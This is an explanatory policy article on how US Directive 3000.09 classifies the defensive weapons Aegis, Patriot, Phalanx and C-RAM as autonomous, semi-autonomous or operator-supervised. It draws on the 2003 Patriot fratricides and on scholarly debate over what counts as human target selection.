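# How US Directive 3000.09 Treats Existing Defensive Weapons: Aegis, Patriot and C-RAM under the 2012 and 2023 Texts

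## The directive, the senior review and the defensive weapons already in service

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets the conditions under which the US armed forces may develop and use weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. Some of these weapons also require approval from three of the department's most senior officials. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the original text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 the White House ordered a further update.

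Some of the weapons that meet the directive's definition of autonomy were in service long before it was issued in 2012. Since the 1980s, American warships and air defense batteries have had settings in which a computer detects an incoming missile, classifies it as a threat and fires while the crew watches. The directive exempts certain uses from senior approval, and these defensive weapons largely fall within the exemptions. Critics argue that the exemptions legitimized what the armed forces were already doing and constrained little of it. How far they are right depends on what the directive requires and how the weapons work.

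### What a directive is, and why this one exists

A directive is an order from the Pentagon's leadership to the rest of the department. The Department of Defense's *DoDD Standards* reserves directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense, and limits them to setting policy, assigning responsibilities and delegating authority. Directive 3000.09 binds the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies. The department can amend or withdraw it through its own procedures because it is not a statute. The 2012 directive was set to expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it or certified it as current. A May 2017 revision, marked "Change 1" in the header of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), updated only titles and references. Congress has since attached some duties to the policy.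 According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and a later law requires notice of any waiver issued under it.

According to the same briefing, US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Officers have made the same mistake. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle." In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen replied that no such requirement appears in the directive or in any other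 department policy. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 text, is equally firm on this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

The demand for a policy came partly from engineers. Robert Work (2021), a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, dates it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* to 2009, when advances in the technology led weapon designers to ask the Secretary's office how much autonomy it would allow. Pressure also came from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, which urged the department in the summer of 2012 to use autonomy "more aggressively" in military missions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' notice of the new directive that November.

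The stated purpose of the 2012 directive is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements," meaning the use of force against people or objects that operators did not intend to attack. Its long list of possible causes includes coding errors, jamming, decoys and human error.

### The definition of an autonomous weapon system

The 2012 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone activates it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." The 2023 directive keeps this definition but drops the word "human." The 2012 glossary defines selecting a target as determining which individual target or specific group of targets the weapon will engage.

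Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how tasks are divided between the operator and the machine. The Congressional Research Service observes that technical sophistication plays no part. The definition doesn't mention machine learning, and ordinary software can be enough. A gun with a 1970s computer may therefore qualify as autonomous, while a much more advanced missile that homes in on a target chosen by its pilot does not. Work explains that a person chooses the target before activating a semi-autonomous weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon finds its own target after a person activates it.

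The definition of an autonomous weapon system expressly includes weapons that operators can override, as long as the weapons need no further input to begin an attack. The 2012 text calls these "human-supervised" and the 2023 text "operator-supervised." The directive excludes, among other things, cyber operations, unarmed platforms, mines, and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### The 2012 senior review

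Under the 2012 directive the route to approval depended on how the armed forces intended to use a weapon. Three classes of use were exempt from senior review and went through the ordinary acquisition process only. One of them, the local-defense exemption, covers supervised autonomous weapons that protect crewed bases and platforms against sudden or massed attack. For any use outside the exempt classes, the service that wanted the weapon had to submit it to three officials:

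- the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy;
- the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, who oversaw the development and purchase of weapons;
- the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the armed forces.

All three officials had to approve the weapon before formal development began and again before fielding. The approval requirement did not cover research and early prototypes, which come before formal development, and Horowitz stresses that the current directive does not regulate them either. The 2012 text lists five things the officials had to ensure before development and six before fielding.

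| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrated that they can do so, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war and the rules of engagement |
| Timing | The weapon completes an engagement in the time its commander and operator intend, or else stops or seeks new input | No separate check |
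| Failure and tampering | The design addresses and minimizes the probability or consequences of failures and of loss of control | Sufficient safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms and information security are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess performance and reliability under those conditions |
| Training | No separate check | Adequate training and doctrine exist, and crews and commanders use them |
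| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can readily understand the interface, follow the system's status, and turn functions on and off |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Most of the checks before fielding require evidence of what officials had earlier accepted as a design or a plan. The timing check requires a weapon to finish within the intended time, or else stop or ask an operator, which prevents it from searching indefinitely. The concern behind this check arose with an earlier weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, the department developed a small loitering weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles and search a box of 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. Tests succeeded, but the weapon never entered service. According to Work, this was because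 leaders feared that the risk of hitting the wrong thing would grow with the area and length of the search.

The human-judgment check is much less definite. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no single level of human judgment that fits every weapon or setting. An official could approve a weapon that fires with nobody watching if people had made sufficiently informed decisions about where, when and why to use it.

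In cases of urgent military need, the three officials could also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive all the senior review's requirements except the legal review. Weapons exempt from senior review still had to comply with the rest of the 2012 directive. They had to allow appropriate human judgment and pass realistic tests and a legal review, and any later software change required new tests to confirm that it had not degraded critical safety features. Combatant commanders could not use or modify a weapon in a way that took it outside the exempt classes without the three officials' approval.

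Both approval points come early in a weapon's life. The weapons described below were all built and in use before the directive existed, so they were already past both points.

### Point defense and area defense

These weapons are all air defense systems, which detect and track threats in the air and, if necessary, shoot them down. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a critical study of such systems, cites an estimate that at least 89 states operate them. Faster aircraft and missiles have driven their automation by leaving crews less time to react.

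Point defense protects one thing, such as a ship or an airfield. Area defense protects everything in a wider zone, so a ship may fire at a missile heading for another ship. Navies layer the two, using long-range missiles to engage an attack far out and short-range guns to stop whatever gets through.

### Phalanx and C-RAM

Phalanx, the Navy's last layer of defense, is a 20-millimeter Gatling gun with its own search and tracking radar. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the service's public fact file, describes it as "inner layer point defense" against anti-ship missiles and aircraft that have penetrated other defenses. The threat became plain in 1967, when Egyptian boats armed with Soviet missiles sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*, and Bode and Watts link the gun's development to that sinking. The Navy tested Phalanx at sea in 1977 and first installed it on the carrier USS *Coral Sea* in 1980.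 A 1999 version added an electro-optical sensor so the gun could also engage small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds of continuous fire.

The crew can run Phalanx from a panel beside the gun or from the ship's combat information center. In manual mode, the computer searches, identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer carries out the whole sequence, including assessing whether it has destroyed the target. Horowitz writes that a person normally controls Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic when more threats are coming in than a person can track and engage. Direct control still relies heavily on the computer, which finds and assesses the threat even in manual mode. Navy ships have used the gun against Houthi missiles in the Red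 Sea.

C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) is the land version of Phalanx. It defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which are small, cheap and in the air only briefly. Deagel's *Mk 15 Phalanx*, an entry in an online catalog of military equipment, dates the land version to 2005 under the name Centurion. The gun and radar are essentially the same as the Navy's. According to doc.surf's *phalanx ciws*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, the land version fires high-explosive incendiary tracer rounds instead of the armor-piercing rounds used on ships. Because the design is shared, C-RAM crews in principle have the same choice as ship crews between firing the gun themselves and letting it fire automatically.

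### Aegis

Aegis is the combat system of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It joins a ship's radar, computers and missiles into what the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) calls "a total weapon system, from detection to kill." The system centers on a computer-based "command and decision" element. Its radar, the AN/SPY series, steers its beams electronically and can search, track more than 100 targets and guide missiles at the same time. The main interceptors are the Standard missiles, which ships launch from vertical cells in the deck. Newer variants can engage ballistic missiles. The first Aegis ship, the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga*, entered service in 1983. Many Aegis ships also carry Phalanx.

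Aegis provides area defense as well as protection for the ship that carries it. In *The shield of the fleet*, an article from the Navy laboratory that tests and certifies the system, Dorina Watermolen (2025) quotes the laboratory's Aegis program director on protecting aircraft carriers and amphibious transport ships. Watermolen also describes the sequence of an engagement, which can take seconds. The radar detects an object, and the computers merge data from several sensors into a single track. Operators then choose a weapon, while the weapon control system calculates when to fire and where the missile will meet its target.

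In that account a person still picks the weapon, but crews can delegate more to the software through "doctrine statements," rules entered in advance that define an automatic action for any track that meets stated conditions. For instance, a crew might set conditions for speed, height and heading that fit a sea-skimming missile and few other things. Work places Aegis among the systems with an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, and adds that the crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. So the human decision may come at the moment of firing or hours earlier, when someone wrote the rule.

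### Patriot

Patriot is the Army's mobile air and missile defense system. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) lists its targets as aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Its phased-array radar has a range of more than 100 kilometers and can detect, track and prioritize over 100 potential targets. Only the control station is crewed, typically by three operators. The launchers stand apart from it and each hold 4 to 16 interceptors, depending on the type. Older PAC-2 missiles explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 missiles destroy it by hitting it directly. Despite the radar's long range, Patriot is designed mainly for point defense, guarding a specific asset or location.

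The Army activated its first Patriot battalion in May 1982, and John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) dates the initial fielding to January 1984. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began work on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot classifies the objects it detects and recommends a response, but fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

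An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system meant to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where little is friendly. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets, and the Army's first guidance directed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle each step. Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The Congressional Research Service reports that, because of such incidents, the Army no longer uses the automatic mode, though the system retains it. This makes Patriot an awkward case for a definition based on what a weapon *can* do once activated.

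### How the weapons came to be classified

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 directive names Phalanx, C-RAM, Aegis, Patriot or any other weapon. Officials and commentators have inferred from the definitions where these weapons fit. Work classifies Patriot and Aegis as human-supervised autonomous weapon systems. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, also gives Aegis as an example of a supervised autonomous weapon and notes that Aegis and Patriot both have modes with varying levels of autonomy. ARI's policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx alongside Aegis and Patriot among platforms that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

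The inference is strong for the automatic modes, which fit the definition almost word for word. It is weaker for whole weapons, since a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode waits for an operator's decision, and the inclusion of C-RAM rests mostly on its similarity to Phalanx. The people who draw the inference know the policy well, but they do not speak for the department when they publish, and their reasoning can be looser than the text. Horowitz, for example, explains that Phalanx needs no senior review because it is "purely defensive," but neither directive exempts a weapon just for being defensive. To qualify for the 2012 local-defense exemption, a weapon must meet all of the conditions on who supervises it, what it fires at, what it protects and what kind of attack it is meant to stop.

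## Semi-autonomous weapons: when a person counts as having selected the target

Semi-autonomous weapon systems are the broadest class exempt from senior review. Both texts of the directive define one as a weapon that, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The exemption in the 2012 directive covers lethal force and does not rule out attacks on people. Unlike the local-defense exemption, it sets no conditions on what the weapon protects or what kind of attack it stops. If a person selects the target every time a Patriot battery or an Aegis ship fires, the local-defense conditions do not apply.

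### Intention and the operator

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do without an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one its users *intend* to engage only what an operator has selected. A weapon that can work either way may therefore meet both definitions, as Patriot does while the Army leaves its automatic mode unused. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a newer example, the Altius drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still decides whether it attacks a target it has found, so in practice its users run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. The 2012 directive relies on intended use in such cases, while the 2023 directive withholds the exemption from a weapon with any mode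 in which its users intend it to act autonomously.

Because the test is intention, a malfunction does not change a weapon's category. A missile that strikes the wrong ship has caused an unintended engagement, but it is still semi-autonomous if its crew meant it to hit only the ship they had chosen.

The 2012 glossary defines "operator" only as "a person who operates a weapon system," and the 2023 text adds platforms. In Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015), Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, asked whether the operator is the airman who pushes the button, the commander who gives the order or the programmer who supplies the software's training data. Roff mistakenly wrote that the directive left the term undefined, but the definition is too brief to settle the question. The answer matters for Aegis, where the person who wrote an engagement rule may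 not be at the console when the ship fires.

### What the machine may still do

Both texts allow a semi-autonomous weapon to automate most of an engagement. Their list of permitted functions is expressly incomplete, and it includes:

- acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, which means finding an object, following it and working out what it is;
- cueing, or bringing a potential target to the operator's attention;
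- prioritizing the targets that the operator has selected;
- timing the shot;
- guiding the munition in the last stage of its flight so that it homes in on the selected target.

The operator must keep control of the decision to select targets. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives a similar list of tasks and also separates selecting specific targets from identifying, cueing and prioritizing them. Mark Gubrud (2015), who favors a treaty against autonomous weapons, points out that a semi-autonomous weapon may therefore have every technical capability of a fully autonomous one except selection.

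Fire-and-forget munitions have their own provision because nobody steers them after launch. Some lock on to a target only in flight, when their guidance sensor, called the seeker, switches on. The seeker can then home in on any suitable object within its "acquisition basket," the area it can search. Both texts classify such munitions as semi-autonomous if crews rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets an operator has selected. In practice, crews do this largely by choosing where and when to fire. The provision does not require certainty, so a neutral ship that strays into the basket does not make the missile an autonomous weapon.

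This technology is old. Gubrud says that Scharre and Horowitz cite a Nazi-era German torpedo that homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. Gubrud objects that the directive exempts these weapons while implicitly admitting that they act autonomously after launch. Under the provision, an air defense battery's category depends on who chose the target it fired at, so an interceptor with its own seeker does not by itself make the battery autonomous.

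The 2012 directive also requires semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they do not select and engage new targets if communications fail. They may continue against a target that an authorized operator has already selected. Ukraine's drones worked roughly this way in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. Just Security reports that operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and that the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio signal. The exemption in the 2023 directive does not repeat the rule. The rule may no longer be needed, since a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and fall outside the exemption.

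### Target selection and the specific target group

The 2012 directive defines target selection as the "determination" that one target, or one specific group, "is to be engaged," which plainly describes a decision to attack. The 2023 directive defines it as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement." This wording is harder to reconcile with the list of functions permitted to a semi-autonomous weapon, which include identifying potential targets by itself.

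The words "for engagement" probably resolve the difficulty. A computer that labels a track as a ballistic missile has identified a potential target, and someone selects that target by deciding that the battery will fire at it. Neither text specifies how the operator must reach that decision or how long before the attack. Gubrud notes that an operator can select a target before the weapon begins to look for it.

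An operator may select several targets at once if they form a specific target group. The 2012 directive does not define this phrase. The 2023 directive defines it as "a discrete group of potential targets." Its examples include one flight of enemy aircraft, one tank formation and one flotilla. The definition excludes a general class of targets and a specific type of target, such as one model of tank or aircraft. An operator can therefore select the four bombers now approaching from the north, but cannot select "bombers of this model" and leave the weapon to find some.

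The 2023 definition's exclusion of target types matters for weapons whose status was debatable under the 2012 text. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar transmitters and attacks them. In 2015 Roff listed it among weapons still considered semi-autonomous because a person had chosen hostile radar emitters as the target beforehand. Hostile radar emitters are a type of target, so under the 2023 definition that choice would not be enough to make the Harpy semi-autonomous unless the operator had a particular radar in mind. A Just Security article published while the 2023 text was in force calls the Harpy arguably autonomous.

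The directive is less clear about how closely a target group must stay together. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation was a specific target group when the commander approved the attack, but the directive does not specify whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks thought to have belonged to it. This matters more the longer a weapon takes to reach its target. Patriot and Phalanx engage targets that their radars are tracking, usually within seconds or minutes, so their crews have less reason to worry that the group they approved has dispersed.

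### Three cases from air defense

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery's computer recommends engaging a ballistic missile, and the operator approves, then considers the next track. A person has selected each target, because the battery could not fire until the operator decided that it should. Both texts permit the computer to identify the missile and cue it to the operator. This arrangement matches the description of a semi-autonomous system in *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Such a system takes some action, then stops and waits for a person to take "a positive action" before it continues.

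An operator who approves every recommendation almost immediately still satisfies the definition, because it specifies who must make the decision but not how carefully. Any objection to hasty approval falls under the separate requirement of appropriate human judgment, which also applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

An operator who authorizes fire on an entire raid, such as eight missiles that the radar is tracking toward one base, has also selected the targets if the raid is a specific target group. The 2023 glossary's examples of such groups include a flight of aircraft but not missiles. These examples are only illustrations, however, and eight tracked missiles seem at least as discrete as a flight of aircraft. The computer may then decide which missile to engage first and when to fire. The 2012 text supports the same conclusion less firmly because it doesn't explain what makes a group specific.

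The approval covers only that raid. If a ninth missile appears from another direction and the system fires at it without further approval, nobody has selected it. Neither text deals with the harder case, in which the ninth missile belonged to the original salvo but the radar picked it up late. The operator meant to stop the whole salvo, but had seen only eight missiles when approving the engagement.

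An Aegis crew can go further and set its criteria in a doctrine statement before any attack begins. The ship then fires automatically on whatever meets them. Under the 2023 directive, no person has selected those targets, because the crew wrote the rule before there was a particular missile or raid to choose. However detailed the rule is, it identifies a type of target, and the glossary does not count identifying a type as selecting a target. Aegis is therefore acting as an autonomous weapon system, and as an operator-supervised one if the crew can stop an engagement in time.

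The 2012 text supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The crew has made a determination about a kind of object, not about "an individual target or a specific group of targets." Scharre and Sayler (2016) also describe an autonomous weapon as one that is free to select its own targets according to preprogrammed parameters. They had in mind weapons that search a wide area after launch, which a ship defending itself does not do, but the person and the machine divide the work in the same way.

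Roff (2016) defends the opposite reading in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, arguing that a weapon scanning for a programmed signature is searching for a preselected target. On this view, a person selected the target by programming its parameters, and the weapon is merely automatic. Roff thought it highly unlikely that any state would call existing systems such as counter-rocket and mortar defenses autonomous just because they sense targets and fire on them. Yet Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, reports that participants in United Nations talks had cited the American counter-rocket system as one of the few deployed weapons that appeared to be autonomous. Roff's reading is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 definition of a specific target group. If programming a description counted as selecting a target, an operator could select a model of aircraft,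 which the glossary rules out.

If a crew already has a raid on its screens and switches on a rule whose criteria cover only those missiles, the rule works much like an approval to fire on that raid. But if the crew leaves the rule on for the rest of the night, the ship may fire on missiles that nobody had seen when the rule took effect.

### The dispute over "select"

More broadly, Roff calls the boundary between the two categories a "distinction without difference." A military could describe almost any weapon as semi-autonomous by pointing to some earlier human choice. Roff gives the example of a weapon that learns to recognize targets from training data. By common sense, Roff writes, a person who chose the data has not selected the targets, but militaries may say otherwise. Conn quotes a shorter version of the objection, where Roff asks whether "select" means "detect." The ambiguity has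 spread beyond the Pentagon. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, describes the 2012 wording as the most commonly cited state definition and reports that other bodies, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, have used it as a starting point for their own.

Gubrud asks what an operator must do to select a target. Selection might mean a commander's decision, an instruction to the weapon, or a "Go" after the machine signals that it has found something. Operators might specify a target by name, type, location or behavior. Gubrud worries that the answers will become more permissive as the technology improves, and cites the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, then entering production, as a warning. The manufacturer's video depicts the missile steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and identifying the one ship it will attack among others nearby, all without contact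 with a person. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics event whether the missile was autonomous and got no answer. The Pentagon later confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classified the missile as semi-autonomous.

That classification is defensible if an operator has selected a particular fleet, because the missile then chooses within a specific target group. It is much harder to defend if the operator has supplied only a search area and a description of enemy ships.

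Scharre and Horowitz replied that the test should be who decides to attack the specific targets. Their proposed wording appears in the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a primer for that year's talks. A semi-autonomous weapon would be one intended to engage only those targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged." An autonomous weapon would be one intended to select and engage targets where a human has made no such decision. Unlike the directive, this wording applies the test of intention to both categories. Gubrud says that Scharre and Horowitz also wanted to avoid calling anything a weapon does a "decision," since that could raise murky questions about machine intelligence and free will. In their working paper, they also argue for a narrow category of autonomous weapons, saying that a definition that covers many existing weapons is almost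 certainly wrong because it misses what is new about future ones.

Gubrud answers that the new wording clarifies very little and that machines plainly do make decisions. An anti-ship missile has to distinguish a warship from a cruise liner using uncertain radar or infrared signals. Its software scores the match and attacks if the score is above a set threshold. Its designers cannot set that threshold at complete certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything. A distant operator may have chosen the enemy cruiser, but the missile determines which object in front of it is that cruiser.

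Scharre and Horowitz's reply helps with the air defense cases by distinguishing the Patriot operator, who has decided to engage a specific missile, from the Aegis crew, who only wrote a rule the day before. It helps less when the attack comes long after the decision, because the weapon must then identify which objects the decision covered. The 2023 definition of a specific target group meets part of the objection. It answers Gubrud's question about selection by type, and it weakens the claim that choosing training data amounts to selecting targets, since software trained this way recognizes kinds of objects. But although Horowitz's office wrote the 2023 text, it did not adopt the phrase "has decided," and it replaced "determination" with the vaguer "identification."

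Gubrud calls a weapon nearly autonomous if it needs only a person's "Go," because engineers could readily modify it to work without that signal. Patriot in semi-automatic mode fits this category, and it wouldn't need modifying because it already has an automatic mode.

Gubrud would drop the selection test and call any weapon autonomous once it can complete an engagement without further human intervention. Many homing missiles would then count as autonomous, as would Aegis when it fires under preset criteria. Gubrud would not ban them all. A treaty could list permitted classes, including automated defenses against incoming munitions, and attach conditions such as range limits, a ban on automatic return fire and human supervision.

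## Operator-supervised weapons: whether a person can stop an engagement in time

An Aegis ship acts as an autonomous weapon system if it fires on missiles that nobody had seen when the crew set its rule. It can avoid senior review under the local-defense exemption only if it is also an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines such a system as an autonomous weapon designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements," including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." The 2012 definition is the same in substance.

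### What the operator must be able to do

Under the definition, the operator must be able to intervene and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed.

Both texts define failure to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. A crew that misreads its display has therefore caused a failure under the directive even if every component works, so the operator who is meant to guard against failures can also cause them.

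Neither text defines "unacceptable levels of damage." The closest guidance is in the definition of an unintended engagement, which refers to collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each engagement or to a series of them. If it applies to each, an operator must be able to stop the weapon before it destroys a single friendly aircraft, whereas if it applies to a series, the operator need only be able to stop the weapon before one mistaken engagement is followed by many more.

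Under the definition, a weapon is operator-supervised if it is designed to let operators stop an engagement, whether or not they ever do so or are likely to notice a reason to. Other provisions require trained crews, understandable controls and feedback on the system's status, which partly address the risk that an operator will miss an error.

Supervision does not make a weapon semi-autonomous either, because the weapon still shoots if the operator does nothing.

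### How many seconds the operator has

The value of a stop control depends on how long the operator has to decide. Simple geometry gives a rough estimate of that time for Phalanx and C-RAM. The speeds, distances and processing times below are assumed round numbers, not performance data for either weapon.

A sea-skimming missile flies low so that the curve of the earth hides it. The distance in kilometers at which a ship's radar can first detect it is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. For a radar at 15 meters and a missile at 5 meters, this is about 25 kilometers. A missile flying just below the speed of sound, at 300 meters per second, would reach the ship about 83 seconds later. If the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometers and the software takes 5 seconds to track and classify the missile, the operator has about 73 seconds to check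 the target before the gun fires, or 10 seconds if the radar first detects the missile at 6 kilometers.

Ignoring air resistance, a mortar round's time of flight is √(2R tan θ / g), where R is the range, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. A round fired from 3 kilometers away at 60 degrees is in the air for about 32 seconds. It comes within 1.5 kilometers of a gun near the point of impact after about 22 seconds. If the radar detects the round 5 seconds after launch and the software again needs 5 seconds, the operator has 12 seconds.

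| Threat | Detection | Seconds to check before the gun fires | Seconds in which the gun can fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 meters per second | At 25 kilometers | 73 | 3 |
| Missile at 300 meters per second | At 6 kilometers | 10 | 3 |
| Missile at 900 meters per second | At 25 kilometers | 21 | 1 |
| Missile at 900 meters per second | At 6 kilometers | 0 | 1 |
| Mortar round from 3 kilometers | 5 seconds after launch | 12 | 8 |

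The last column assumes that the gun must destroy the target at least 500 meters away.

In 73 seconds an operator could compare the track with another ship's data, ask whether a friendly aircraft is due, and check for a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Ten or twelve seconds might be enough to notice one thing, such as a known helicopter on the same bearing. If there is no time at all, a person can only decide beforehand whether to leave the gun in automatic mode.

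Stopping the gun once it has started is harder still, because Phalanx fires 75 rounds for every second the operator takes to react, and nobody can recall them. But supervision matters most when the target is not a missile. A friendly helicopter, for example, would usually approach more slowly than a missile and give the operator more time than the table suggests. Few friendly objects move like a mortar round, so for C-RAM, misidentification is probably less of a danger than an aircraft crossing the line of fire.

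More time does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about four minutes after it appeared on the ship's radar, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. By one reconstruction, the system had given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. This may be why several crew members reported that the airliner was descending.

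### The Tornado

The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 came nine years before the directive, but the inquiries into them describe what the crews saw and did in enough detail to test the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, reports that the battery sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no answer, and that the crew fired in self-defense because the track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The interceptor killed both airmen.

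The inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries but did not have the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered types found around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew without a full picture of the airspace. The battery was also working apart from its headquarters, which the inquiry calls "autonomous" operation and lists as a contributory factor.

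The crew had about one minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could have prevented the shootdown, but nothing on their display indicated that they should. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

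Published accounts disagree about which mode the battery was in. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that it was in a semi-autonomous mode and that an operator authorized the shot. Hawley implies that the automatic mode was already in use, since he describes a change made after the shootdown as a way for Patriot to "remain" in it. The Defense Science Board (2005) calls the operating protocol in the war "largely automatic," but its public summary doesn't give the mode for each incident, and the full report is classified. The British summary doesn't give the mode either, but it says the crew launched the missile, which fits Scharre's account better. Scharre and Hawley could both be right if the automatic setting applied only to ballistic missiles.

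If Scharre is right, the battery was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon. The Tornado case would then show how easily a person can approve a wrong target, but it would be only indirect evidence about whether a person can stop a weapon that fires by default.

### The F/A-18

The second shootdown is a more direct test because Hawley and Scharre agree that Patriot was in automatic mode. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but apparently wanted a "second look" before it could fire.

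On 2 April Patriot reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* describes how Patriot radars operating close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks." The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an engagement. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. In Hawley's account, the interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on a nearby Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

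Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, The Washington Post (2004) reported. The two accounts are compatible if the false track came from radars following the jet itself. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the public summary did not explain how.

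The operators could have prevented the loss by keeping the launchers on standby or by aborting the interceptor in flight. An Army board concluded that there had been enough evidence to end the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias because the crews did what they had been trained to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18.

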